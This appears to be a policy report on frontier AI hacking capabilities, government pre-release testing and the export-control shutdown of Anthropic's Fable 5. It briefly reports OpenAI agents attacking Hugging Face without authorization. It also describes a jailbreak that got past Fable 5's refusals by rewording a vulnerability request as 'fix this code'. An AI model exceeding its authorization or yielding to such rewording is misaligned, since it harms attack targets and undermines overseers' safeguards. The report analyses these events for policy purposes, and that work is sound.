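If the horizon doubles every eight months, it becomes 2.8 times as long in a year, and if it doubles every 4.7 months, it becomes 5.9 times as long. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both outperformed both trends.

The estimate has several weaknesses. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the suite was too easy to measure it properly. AISI had timed human experts on little more than a third of the tasks and relied on estimated times for the rest. It also limited how much text each model could produce, so the results understate what a well-funded attacker could get from one. However, the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. The tests therefore support the claim that progress is fast, but they can't show when a model will defeat a bank's security team.

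In September 2026, *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. In the 2025 version of the framework, a model reached this level if it could, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. The rating is a much stronger claim than AISI made about Mythos Preview because it concerns defended systems, but it is OpenAI's judgment of its own product. OpenAI had a commercial reason to avoid a rating that restricts sales, which makes the rating more credible, though the rating also advertises the model's capabilities.

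### Cheaper models and the open-weight lag

If cheap models could do the same work, holding back Mythos Preview would not protect anyone. As evidence that they can, skeptics most often cite Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort's company, AISLE, sells an AI system that finds and fixes software flaws. He took flaws that Anthropic had publicized, isolated the relevant code and gave it to eight small, cheap models. All eight spotted a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Only one fully explained a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, and a second explained part of it.

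Fort acknowledges that he did not test whether these models could search a whole program or build a working attack. The models also raised many false alarms. When he showed six of them the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, only one correctly labeled it safe every time. His results support his narrower argument that much of the value lies in the surrounding system that chooses where the model looks and checks its answers.

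*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by a writer with a background in security testing, reports a less favorable experiment. Semgrep, which makes code-scanning products, told several models to look for vulnerabilities in the files that contained the same two flaws, and none found either one. The essay points out that Fort had given his models much more help, including a strong hint about the OpenBSD flaw. It also notes that Schneier, who cited AISLE's research when he called Mythos "marketing hype", advises AISLE.

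GPT-5.5 is a more serious challenge to Anthropic's position, because it was already on public sale. AISI found that it finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as often as the first version of Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* described the two as roughly equal. The forum essay describes them as roughly equal at general hacking but not at exploiting flaws. On ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 bugs in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview achieved full takeover, the most serious result, on 16 to 18 bugs, while GPT-5.5 did so on one or two.

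Results on real software vary too. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program cURL, expected a long list of flaws from Mythos Preview and got one of low severity. He called the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". But cURL is small, and researchers had already examined it with several AI tools. Firefox is much more complicated, and Mythos Preview accounted for 271 of the 423 security fixes that Mozilla made in April. Schneier flatly denies that the model is better at finding flaws, which is hard to reconcile with the ExploitBench and Firefox results. However, Anthropic's lead over its competitors was narrower than its announcement implied.

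**Open-weight models will close some of the gap.** Anyone can download and modify these models. Anthropic expects many companies to build models as capable as Mythos Preview soon. Dean Ball, quoted in the forum essay, predicts that other countries will have them "within a year or two". Kapoor and Narayanan say open models generally lag by months. These are forecasts or broad comparisons, and Fort's experiment doesn't measure the lag either, because his open models never had to carry out an attack.

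On AISI's February trend, a model six months behind the best could handle cyber tasks about 40 percent as long as the best model can, and one a year behind could handle tasks about 17 percent as long. Those ratios can understate the danger, because a criminal attacking a poorly defended clinic needs only a model good enough for that clinic. The important measure is how many months defenders have before such a model becomes freely available. A year would probably be enough for Mozilla, which fixes hundreds of flaws at a time, but not for the volunteer projects on Anthropic's list at their present pace.

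### Recorded misuse so far

Attacks on newly disclosed flaws have not risen nearly as fast as the discovery of flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) traced 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers had found with AI. It confirmed attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, which was about the same as the rate for all vulnerabilities. Attackers had used one of 126 published vulnerabilities from Anthropic's work.

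Researchers published 45 percent more vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but the number newly known to be under attack grew by only 10 percent. About 200 came under attack within a month of publication, close to the figures for 2024 and 2025. Among exploited vulnerabilities, though, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. Garrity concluded that the danger had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today" but not imaginary.

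His main statistic is narrower than it seems because it tracks only what happened to flaws that researchers found with AI and reported, often to someone who could fix them. The 1,061 would not include a flaw that a criminal group found with a model and kept secret, or an attack in which AI helped someone exploit an old flaw or write a convincing email. Recorded Future (2026), which studied AI-enabled attacks more directly, found that they became more visible in the first half of the year, and that most added AI to existing methods and did not run autonomously.

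The figures also cover only a short period, from January to June. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and kept it from the public, so the figures provide little evidence of what would happen if anyone could use such a model. The most dramatic AI attack of the summer, on the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July, doesn't provide that evidence either, because OpenAI's own agents carried it out without authorization and nobody had set out to misuse them.

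### Biological weapons

One randomized laboratory trial has tested part of Amodei's 2023 warning to the Senate about biological attacks. It involved 153 novices, some of whom could use AI models from mid-2025. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it. The difference was not statistically significant.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It can't rule out a smaller effect, because so few people in either group succeeded. The percentages are consistent with four successes among 77 people with AI and five among 76 without it. Even if ten people in the AI group had succeeded, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been significant at the usual 5 percent level. A smaller effect could still matter, because a terrorist group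 might need only one successful member.

No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. The older trial may be out of date, given that Anthropic's previous model almost never succeeded at writing exploits and Mythos Preview often did. Biology may not follow the same pattern. A model can immediately test whether its code works, whereas a beginner in a laboratory has to grow cells, handle equipment and notice mistakes that a chatbot cannot detect.

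In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. Both can be true because a model can save experts time on a known weapon without helping them invent a new one. Neither statement conflicts with the trial, which tested novices rather than well-resourced actors.

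This leaves a large gap in the public evidence. The trial measured what beginners did, but with old models. The company assessed a recent model and more dangerous users, but outsiders have to take much of that assessment on trust. A trial of experienced biologists using current models would be more useful than another round of written questions, though its organizers would need to choose harmless tasks and might have to keep some results secret.

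### From capability to emergency

Skeptics can make a reasonable case from this evidence. The simulated networks had no defenders, and a publicly available model matched Mythos Preview on one of them. Attacks on new flaws rose only modestly in the first half of the year. The best biology trial found no significant benefit to novices. The companies that describe their models as dangerous also benefit from the publicity.

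People who want the government to act reply that records of harm come late. Garrity himself notes that evidence of an attack often appears months or years after a flaw becomes public. By the time the figures rise, open-weight models may have caught up and thousands of known flaws may still be unpatched. A government that waited until then would have missed the months when it could have helped.

Like the earlier case for disaster planning, this reply supports preparation better than it supports emergency orders against a developer. Preparation includes paying maintainers, helping hospitals update their systems and testing new models. Anthropic had already withheld its model. An order stopping further work on Mythos Preview in April would have left GPT-5.5 on sale and taken a useful tool away from Mozilla and other defenders. In the earlier worked example, such an order would have averted at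 most a small share of the loss, and might have increased it.

Stronger evidence could change that judgment. If independent testers showed that a model could reliably break into defended hospitals or power companies, and its developer still intended to publish the weights, a narrow power to delay publication would have a clear purpose and might allow time for repairs. OpenAI's rating of Astra suggests that the first condition may be close to being met. An outside test against active defenders would be a far better basis for ordering a delay than the developer's own rating.

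The case for government information-gathering is already strong. Anthropic knew about Mythos Preview's abilities before the public did. It had been discussing them with American officials, but Biden's reporting requirement for developers was gone, so the government depended largely on the company's willingness to talk. A less cautious developer might have said nothing until launch. The White House responded in June with an executive order on testing models before release. However, a single test would not be enough. AISI tested two versions of the same model, and officials who had tested only the first would not have known that a later one could complete the industrial simulation.

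## The June 2026 executive order on testing models before release

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to let the government test their most capable models before outside organizations get them. It gives officials no new power to compel a test or block a release. Yet by the end of June OpenAI was holding back a finished model because the White House had asked it to, and critics have since argued that developers can't refuse in practice.

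### How the procedure works

The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test and a voluntary framework for using it. A model would go through five steps:

1. The developer approaches the government to find out whether a model it is working on is likely to be covered.
2. Officials measure the model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark.
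3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence agency, decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". He consults the White House's cyber and science advisers and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.
4. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
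5. The developer and officials together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days in the order run up to a model's release to partners, though many news reports described them as a wait before public release. A developer that planned to give a model to banks and software companies on 1 October could give the government access on 1 September. The public might then wait until November or later, because the order sets no length for the partner stage. The order also does not specify what happens if a test reveals a serious danger.

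Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This gives developers limited protection, because it covers only what section 3 authorizes, and another section preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws. The order also creates no right that a company could enforce in court. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take two models offline, which nothing in the order prohibited.

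Breaking Defense (2026) argued that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking, even though the rest of the system is voluntary. This is probably right for a model on public sale, which the agency can test as any customer could. The agency still needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model.

### Earlier agreements and the cancelled signing

Before the order, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, was already testing models from the leading developers on a voluntary basis. Two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service noted that these agreements did not include every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the results.

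In early May 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview had shown how well a model could exploit software flaws, the administration began considering a more formal review. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) doubted that the president could make such a review compulsory. They proposed that developers give CAISI two or three weeks with a model before general release. CAISI would use publicly disclosed tests and warn CISA of any danger. CISA could in some circumstances draw on an emergency fund to help exposed organizations. They expected developers to agree, since no company would want to explain after a wave of attacks why it had skipped the test.

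The administration's draft was also voluntary but had a much longer window. According to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026), companies would have submitted models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Officials had negotiated the wording for weeks, and Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support.

Trump was due to sign the draft on Thursday 21 May. According to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised Trump on AI, told him between Wednesday evening and Thursday morning that the reviews could slow development. Trump called off the ceremony when some executives were already on their way to Washington. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reported that the objectors had allies at the National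 Economic Council and on the vice president's staff. In Axios's *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), a source said the draft was "just something doomers wanted", using a dismissive name for people who fear an AI catastrophe. Trump said he did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

Trump signed a revised order less than two weeks later. The main known change was a cut in the government's access period from 90 days to 30, as described in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. At the rate Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February, the length of cyber task that the best models can handle would grow by about 55 percent in 90 days and 16 percent in 30. A model held back for 90 days could therefore be well behind its rivals at launch. The shorter window addresses much of that complaint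 but gives testers less time.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next model arrived before the new procedure existed. The company had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked it to restrict the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Its source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability and denied that the administration had become more heavy-handed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

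On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Accounts differ on how much control officials had over that list. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the partners, and that OpenAI had not expected officials to approve each customer. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release* (2026), citing a report on a message from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to his staff, also described case-by-case approval. If those accounts are right, officials could veto who bought an American product, and no statute or published rule set out how they should decide.

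OpenAI complied but objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept good tools from users and cyber defenders. It also said that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks, and that the model fell short of the "Critical" level in OpenAI's own framework.

After further testing by CAISI and more meetings, the administration cleared a broad launch, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July. The public got the model the next day, 13 days after the limited release. The delay was short for the developer and gave the 20 or so companies that already had access a useful head start. On 21 July, Google said it had given the government early access to another new model, 3.5 Flash Cyber.

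### The framework that the White House kept private

The agencies finished the framework by the deadline of 1 August. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and on 4 August officials went through the finished framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The White House decided not to publish the framework, although the order does not classify it as it does the benchmark and the threshold. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

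Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people briefed on the meetings, who are quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August. The framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It leaves out open models and disclaims any restriction on them after release. During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on employee access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to launch rather than early versions.

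| | May draft | Signed order | GPT-5.6 | Framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | The most advanced | Those over a classified cyber threshold | One with "Mythos-like" capability | Closed, state-of-the-art models that pose a security risk |
| Length of review | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days before release to partners | About a month of previews, then 13 days of limited release | Up to 30 days |
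| Officials in charge | National security agencies | NSA director decides coverage | Two White House offices made the request; CAISI tested | Officials from several agencies |

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found no change on 10 September, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found none on 13 October. As of early December, the White House does not appear to have published the framework or named the models that the NSA has designated. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House statement on the 3 December meeting with six AI companies dealt with a separate accord on the companies' internal controls.

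### Whether the order gives defenders time

Supporters say early access lets defenders repair software before attackers have the model, and teaches the government how these systems work. Chris Lehane of OpenAI made the second argument in IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models*. He said agencies know about threats and have classified systems that companies never see, while developers know how to test and safeguard their models.

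The claim about learning is convincing, because testers with access to a model can try attacks the company did not think of, which readers of its report cannot do. Such access helps even if the developer has been honest, because an agency that knows how a certain kind of power station is protected can test the model against a realistic copy of one.

During the 30-day window, only the government has to have the model. Most of the vulnerable software belongs to companies and volunteers, who can use the model to look for flaws only once they become trusted partners. How much time they get depends on the length of the partner stage, which has no minimum. Because open-source software has a backlog of unpatched flaws, another month would help a large company such as Mozilla far more than it would help volunteers.

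The order's lesser-known provisions address this problem more directly. The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse was supposed to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm which ones are real, and decide which patches to prepare and distribute first. That could spare volunteers duplicate or false reports from companies, but somebody still has to write the patches. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the order relied on existing funds and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

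CISA also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* expresses doubt that these organizations have the staff to run such tools safely. On 10 June CISA issued a binding directive telling civilian agencies not to rely mainly on fixed severity scores when choosing what to patch. The directive seems sensible given how much Claude and software maintainers disagreed about severity, and it didn't depend on any developer's cooperation.

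### Objections to the testing

Some critics want the government to learn more than the order allows. A developer can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service also warned that officials might define covered models too narrowly or run out of time to find a problem. The benchmark measures only cyber capability, while Biden's order covered a wider range of dangers. A model that is mediocre at hacking would not be covered, even if it gives useful advice on growing a pathogen.

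The reported exclusion of open models is harder to defend. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, observed that it leaves out the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. No voluntary American scheme would have done much about those, because Alibaba and DeepSeek have little reason to submit their models to the NSA. The exclusion matters more for American developers who publish weights. They cannot withdraw a model after release, so testing it beforehand would be more useful than testing a closed one. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan they were unsure whether they could submit a model at all.

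Testing models just before launch has a similar drawback. Officials get results for the actual product, but the developer may have been using the model internally for months. The limits on staff access during the review would reduce the risk from internal use for at most the last 30 days before launch.

Other objections are about who does the testing and who can check it. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that a public benchmark would show adversaries which exploits the government can detect, but objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role. Developers without security clearances may not learn how their own models scored. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who has met it,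 so nobody outside the agency is in a position to catch its mistakes. It proposes having federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. The centers' staff already do classified work for the government and don't depend on AI companies for money.

That would keep the questions secret while letting other experts judge their quality. But it would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day review. Giving more people access would also slightly increase the risk of theft, a concern the Congressional Research Service raised about this order too.

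These objections are reasons for broader, better-checked tests, not for leaving the government without information. Most of the remedies would not require the power to delay a model's release.

### Objections to control over release

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress argues that the administration has built a licensing system one step at a time. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and then adopted secret rules for later releases. The think tank contends that no developer could treat a request as optional after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The journalist Timothy B. Lee reached much the same conclusion in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), as did people who usually oppose regulation. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan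 that the administration's approach looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's.

Some evidence supports the other side. OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. Officials cleared the model within two weeks. OpenAI, which had supported the order in May, called the limited launch a short-term step. A company might reasonably accept a brief delay to avoid blame for an attack, as Ball and Frazier predicted.

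Still, "de facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6. OpenAI wanted to sell a finished product, the government wanted it to wait, and OpenAI waited until the government agreed. The label fits this case better than it fit Biden's reporting rule. Whether the practice has continued is less certain, because the framework is secret and no developer appears to have publicly tested it by refusing to comply.

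A formal license would be better for developers in one respect, because applicants normally know what they have to prove and can appeal. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained in June that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew the requirements. Participating companies may have learned more from the August framework, but people briefed on it said its central terms remained undefined. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies outside the briefings can't tell whether joining would help them.

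A president can ask companies to submit models for testing without an act of Congress, so the objection about statutory authority applies only when the government pressures them to do so. Ball and Frazier reviewed the Defense Production Act, IEEPA and the Communications Act and found no good basis for compelling a developer to hand over a model. LawAI had defended Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, but only to require reports. If a company agrees to a request because officials could otherwise impose export controls, the legal question is whether a court would uphold those controls, and a company that complies never gets a ruling on that.

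Favoritism is the most speculative charge so far. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving early access to the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee, or approving a model from a company in which the president's family has invested. It doesn't claim either has happened, but early access is valuable, the selection criteria for GPT-5.6's first customers are unknown, and the administration had spent months in court trying to exclude Anthropic from government work. Small developers also told Nolan they feared customers would prefer models that appeared to have government approval.

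The reasons for keeping the benchmark secret do not justify secrecy about partners. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organization does, so that a regional power company could see why it did or didn't qualify. Publishing these criteria would not reveal how the NSA tests for exploits.

The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and it would accept a law giving presidents temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Under such a law, OpenAI could have demanded the reasons for the delay to GPT-5.6 and asked a judge to review them. The delay lasted only 13 days, so the model might have been on sale before the judge ruled, but the next developer would have known what officials could lawfully ask for.

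## The export-control order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign national could use its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that evening. The United States had never before used export controls to cut off access to an AI model, and this was the closest it had come to the emergency halt that disaster planners proposed in 2024.

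### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

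Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also competes with it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the order came about 24 hours after the discovery, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

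Anthropic received the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. It was an "is informed" letter, so it took effect immediately. Anthropic needed a license to export either model or to give any foreign national access to it anywhere in the world. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), based on a copy seen by Bloomberg, reported that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

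The ban became a worldwide shutdown because it depended on nationality rather than location. Anthropic could have tried to block connections from abroad, but it could not tell whether a user in Chicago was Canadian. The R Street Institute pointed out that people sign up for such services without stating their nationality and can easily disguise their location. Anthropic might have been able to build identity checks in a few weeks, but it reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. The ban also covered the company's own foreign employees, including engineers who might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

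Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew all this and used export controls to take Fable 5 off the market for Americans too. It cites an official who told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government's security apparatus was "hardened". The remarks support that reading, since requiring a license for foreigners would be an odd way to give American agencies time if Americans could still use the model.

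Commerce lifted the order in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, along with certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, from the license requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day. In return, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organizations.

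### Two accounts of the bypass

The government never published its evidence, so its account comes mostly from officials' remarks and from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, as summarized in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had demonstrated a bypass that made a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety. A White House official told Politico that the order was a last resort after officials had spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate.

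Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said that the flaws were few, minor and already known, that other public models could find them without a bypass, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, reports that Anthropic also claimed officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum and never genuinely asked it to cooperate.

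| | Government's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What Amazon found | A bypass that made a cyber weapon operable | A narrow bypass that revealed minor, known flaws |
| Other public models | No public comparison | Could find the same flaws |
| Efforts to resolve it | Hours of requests, which Anthropic refused | A 90-minute ultimatum with no technical details |

Later evidence mostly favors Anthropic on the technical question. The company let an outside security expert, Katie Moussouris, read the research paper behind the dispute. As CEPA describes her findings, the researchers took open-source code with known flaws, added some new ones, and asked several models to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code" instead. Moussouris concluded that defenders do such work every day and that the controls harmed American cybersecurity.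 More than a hundred security leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

Anthropic also repeated the tests with other models. Its older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic's first statement did not mention. Every model the company tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write that code too.

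These results show that Amazon's examples were not dangerous, but not how far the same method could go. If asked to fix a large program with a serious unknown flaw, Fable 5 might have found a flaw that weaker models would have missed. Anthropic replies that the method allowed only one borderline behavior and revealed no ability unique to Mythos. An independent tester could have checked this by using the method on harder problems and comparing the results with Mythos 5's, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

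Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. If the true rate were exactly 99 percent and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would still have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and it also monitors for misuse. The new classifier also wrongly blocks ordinary coding requests more often than before.

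Outsiders cannot check which side refused the other's request. Both sides may have been describing the same conversation, in which officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model and the company asked to see evidence first.

### Weights, outputs and access

Commerce relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The law firm thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for using that worry to require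 a license for every foreign person in the world.

Whether the order was lawful depends on what Commerce was controlling. It could have been the model's weights, the dangerous answers the model might give, or any use of the running model.

**The weights are the easiest to control.** They are the technology itself, and the "deemed export" rule treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export. That rule could plausibly cover a foreign engineer who works directly with the weights. But customers never receive the weights, which stay on servers under Anthropic's control. A control on the weights would therefore have left Fable 5 on sale while locking out some of the staff. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading AI companies as high as 70 percent, although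 many of them are citizens or permanent residents, whom the rule would not affect.

**Some answers might count as controlled technology.** The export regulations cover information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein argues that this could include a model's answers if they would help someone build a cyberattack tool that is itself controlled. This argument avoids the difficulty with weights, because an answer clearly reaches the user. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick's letter named the two models without identifying any dangerous answers or the controlled items they might help someone make. A ban on every answer, including recipes and poems, would make sense only as a precaution against faulty safeguards. The legal argument would then depend on the same disputed facts about the bypass.

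Remote access is the most doubtful ground for the order. A person who sends Fable 5 a question gets a reply but sees neither the weights nor the source code. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website when the bureau sent the letter. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release of it.

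The government's best answer is distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the replies to train a copy. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of doing this. Commerce could argue that access counts as a release if it lets a rival reproduce the technology. The Harvard essay responds that programmers can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. Distillation is also a much better reason to restrict customers who send millions of suspicious queries than to cut off a Canadian lawyer who sends ten.

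The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might also have used an exception for widely disseminated software. That defense looks weaker, because the public could use Fable 5 but not download it. IEEPA would not have been a safer choice for the government either. The act's exemption for informational materials might cover a model's answers, although Treasury already uses the act to restrict some cloud services for Russia.

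No court ruled on the order. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike it down, saying the order had done "existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) notes. On the published arguments, Legion had the stronger position on remote access, though a judge might have deferred to the government on national security.

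### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

Congress was already considering a bill to give BIS the power it claimed in June. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026. Senators from both parties had introduced a companion bill the month before. The House bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, offered the text again as an amendment to another bill five days after Lutnick's letter. At the end of June it was still pending.

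The U.S. Congress's *Remote Access Security Act* would add "remote access" to the activities that BIS can license and penalize. It would cover a foreign person who uses a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that this use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The person would not have to be abroad, so a German engineer in San Francisco who used a model on a server in Virginia would apparently be covered.

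The bill would therefore remove the strongest objection to the June order. Commerce would still have to show that the model was an item subject to export controls, but it would no longer have to argue that answering a question amounts to exporting the model.

The bill would do much less to change how Commerce makes such an order. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, including the risk and the likely economic effects, but that duty does not expressly cover private letters to individual companies. The bill also would not require Commerce to publish its evidence, hear from the company or set an end date. If the bill had been law in June, Lutnick could have sent much the same letter and had a better chance of defending it in court.

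### Whether the order justified the speed

The best argument for the export-control order is that it worked within hours. The executive order on testing is voluntary and provides no way to remove a model already on sale. If Amazon had found a bypass that let anyone use Mythos-level hacking abilities, each day of delay could have helped criminals break into hospitals and banks. Officials could not be sure on Friday afternoon that the finding was minor. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the controls, acknowledge that a failure of such a model's safeguards could give a hostile actor real advantages.

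The order was also unusually easy to reverse, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off and on again. Nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded. Mistakenly shutting down a hosted model for a short time does far less harm than a permanent ban, so the power to order a temporary shutdown is easier to defend.

The order lasted 18 days, which weakens this argument. Uncertainty on the first evening might justify a pause over the weekend, but not one of more than two weeks unless new evidence confirms the danger. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for that evidence in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They wanted to know which tests he had relied on, whether Commerce had applied the same standard to other models, and what would persuade him to lift the ban. Without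 an answer to the last question, Anthropic could only negotiate.

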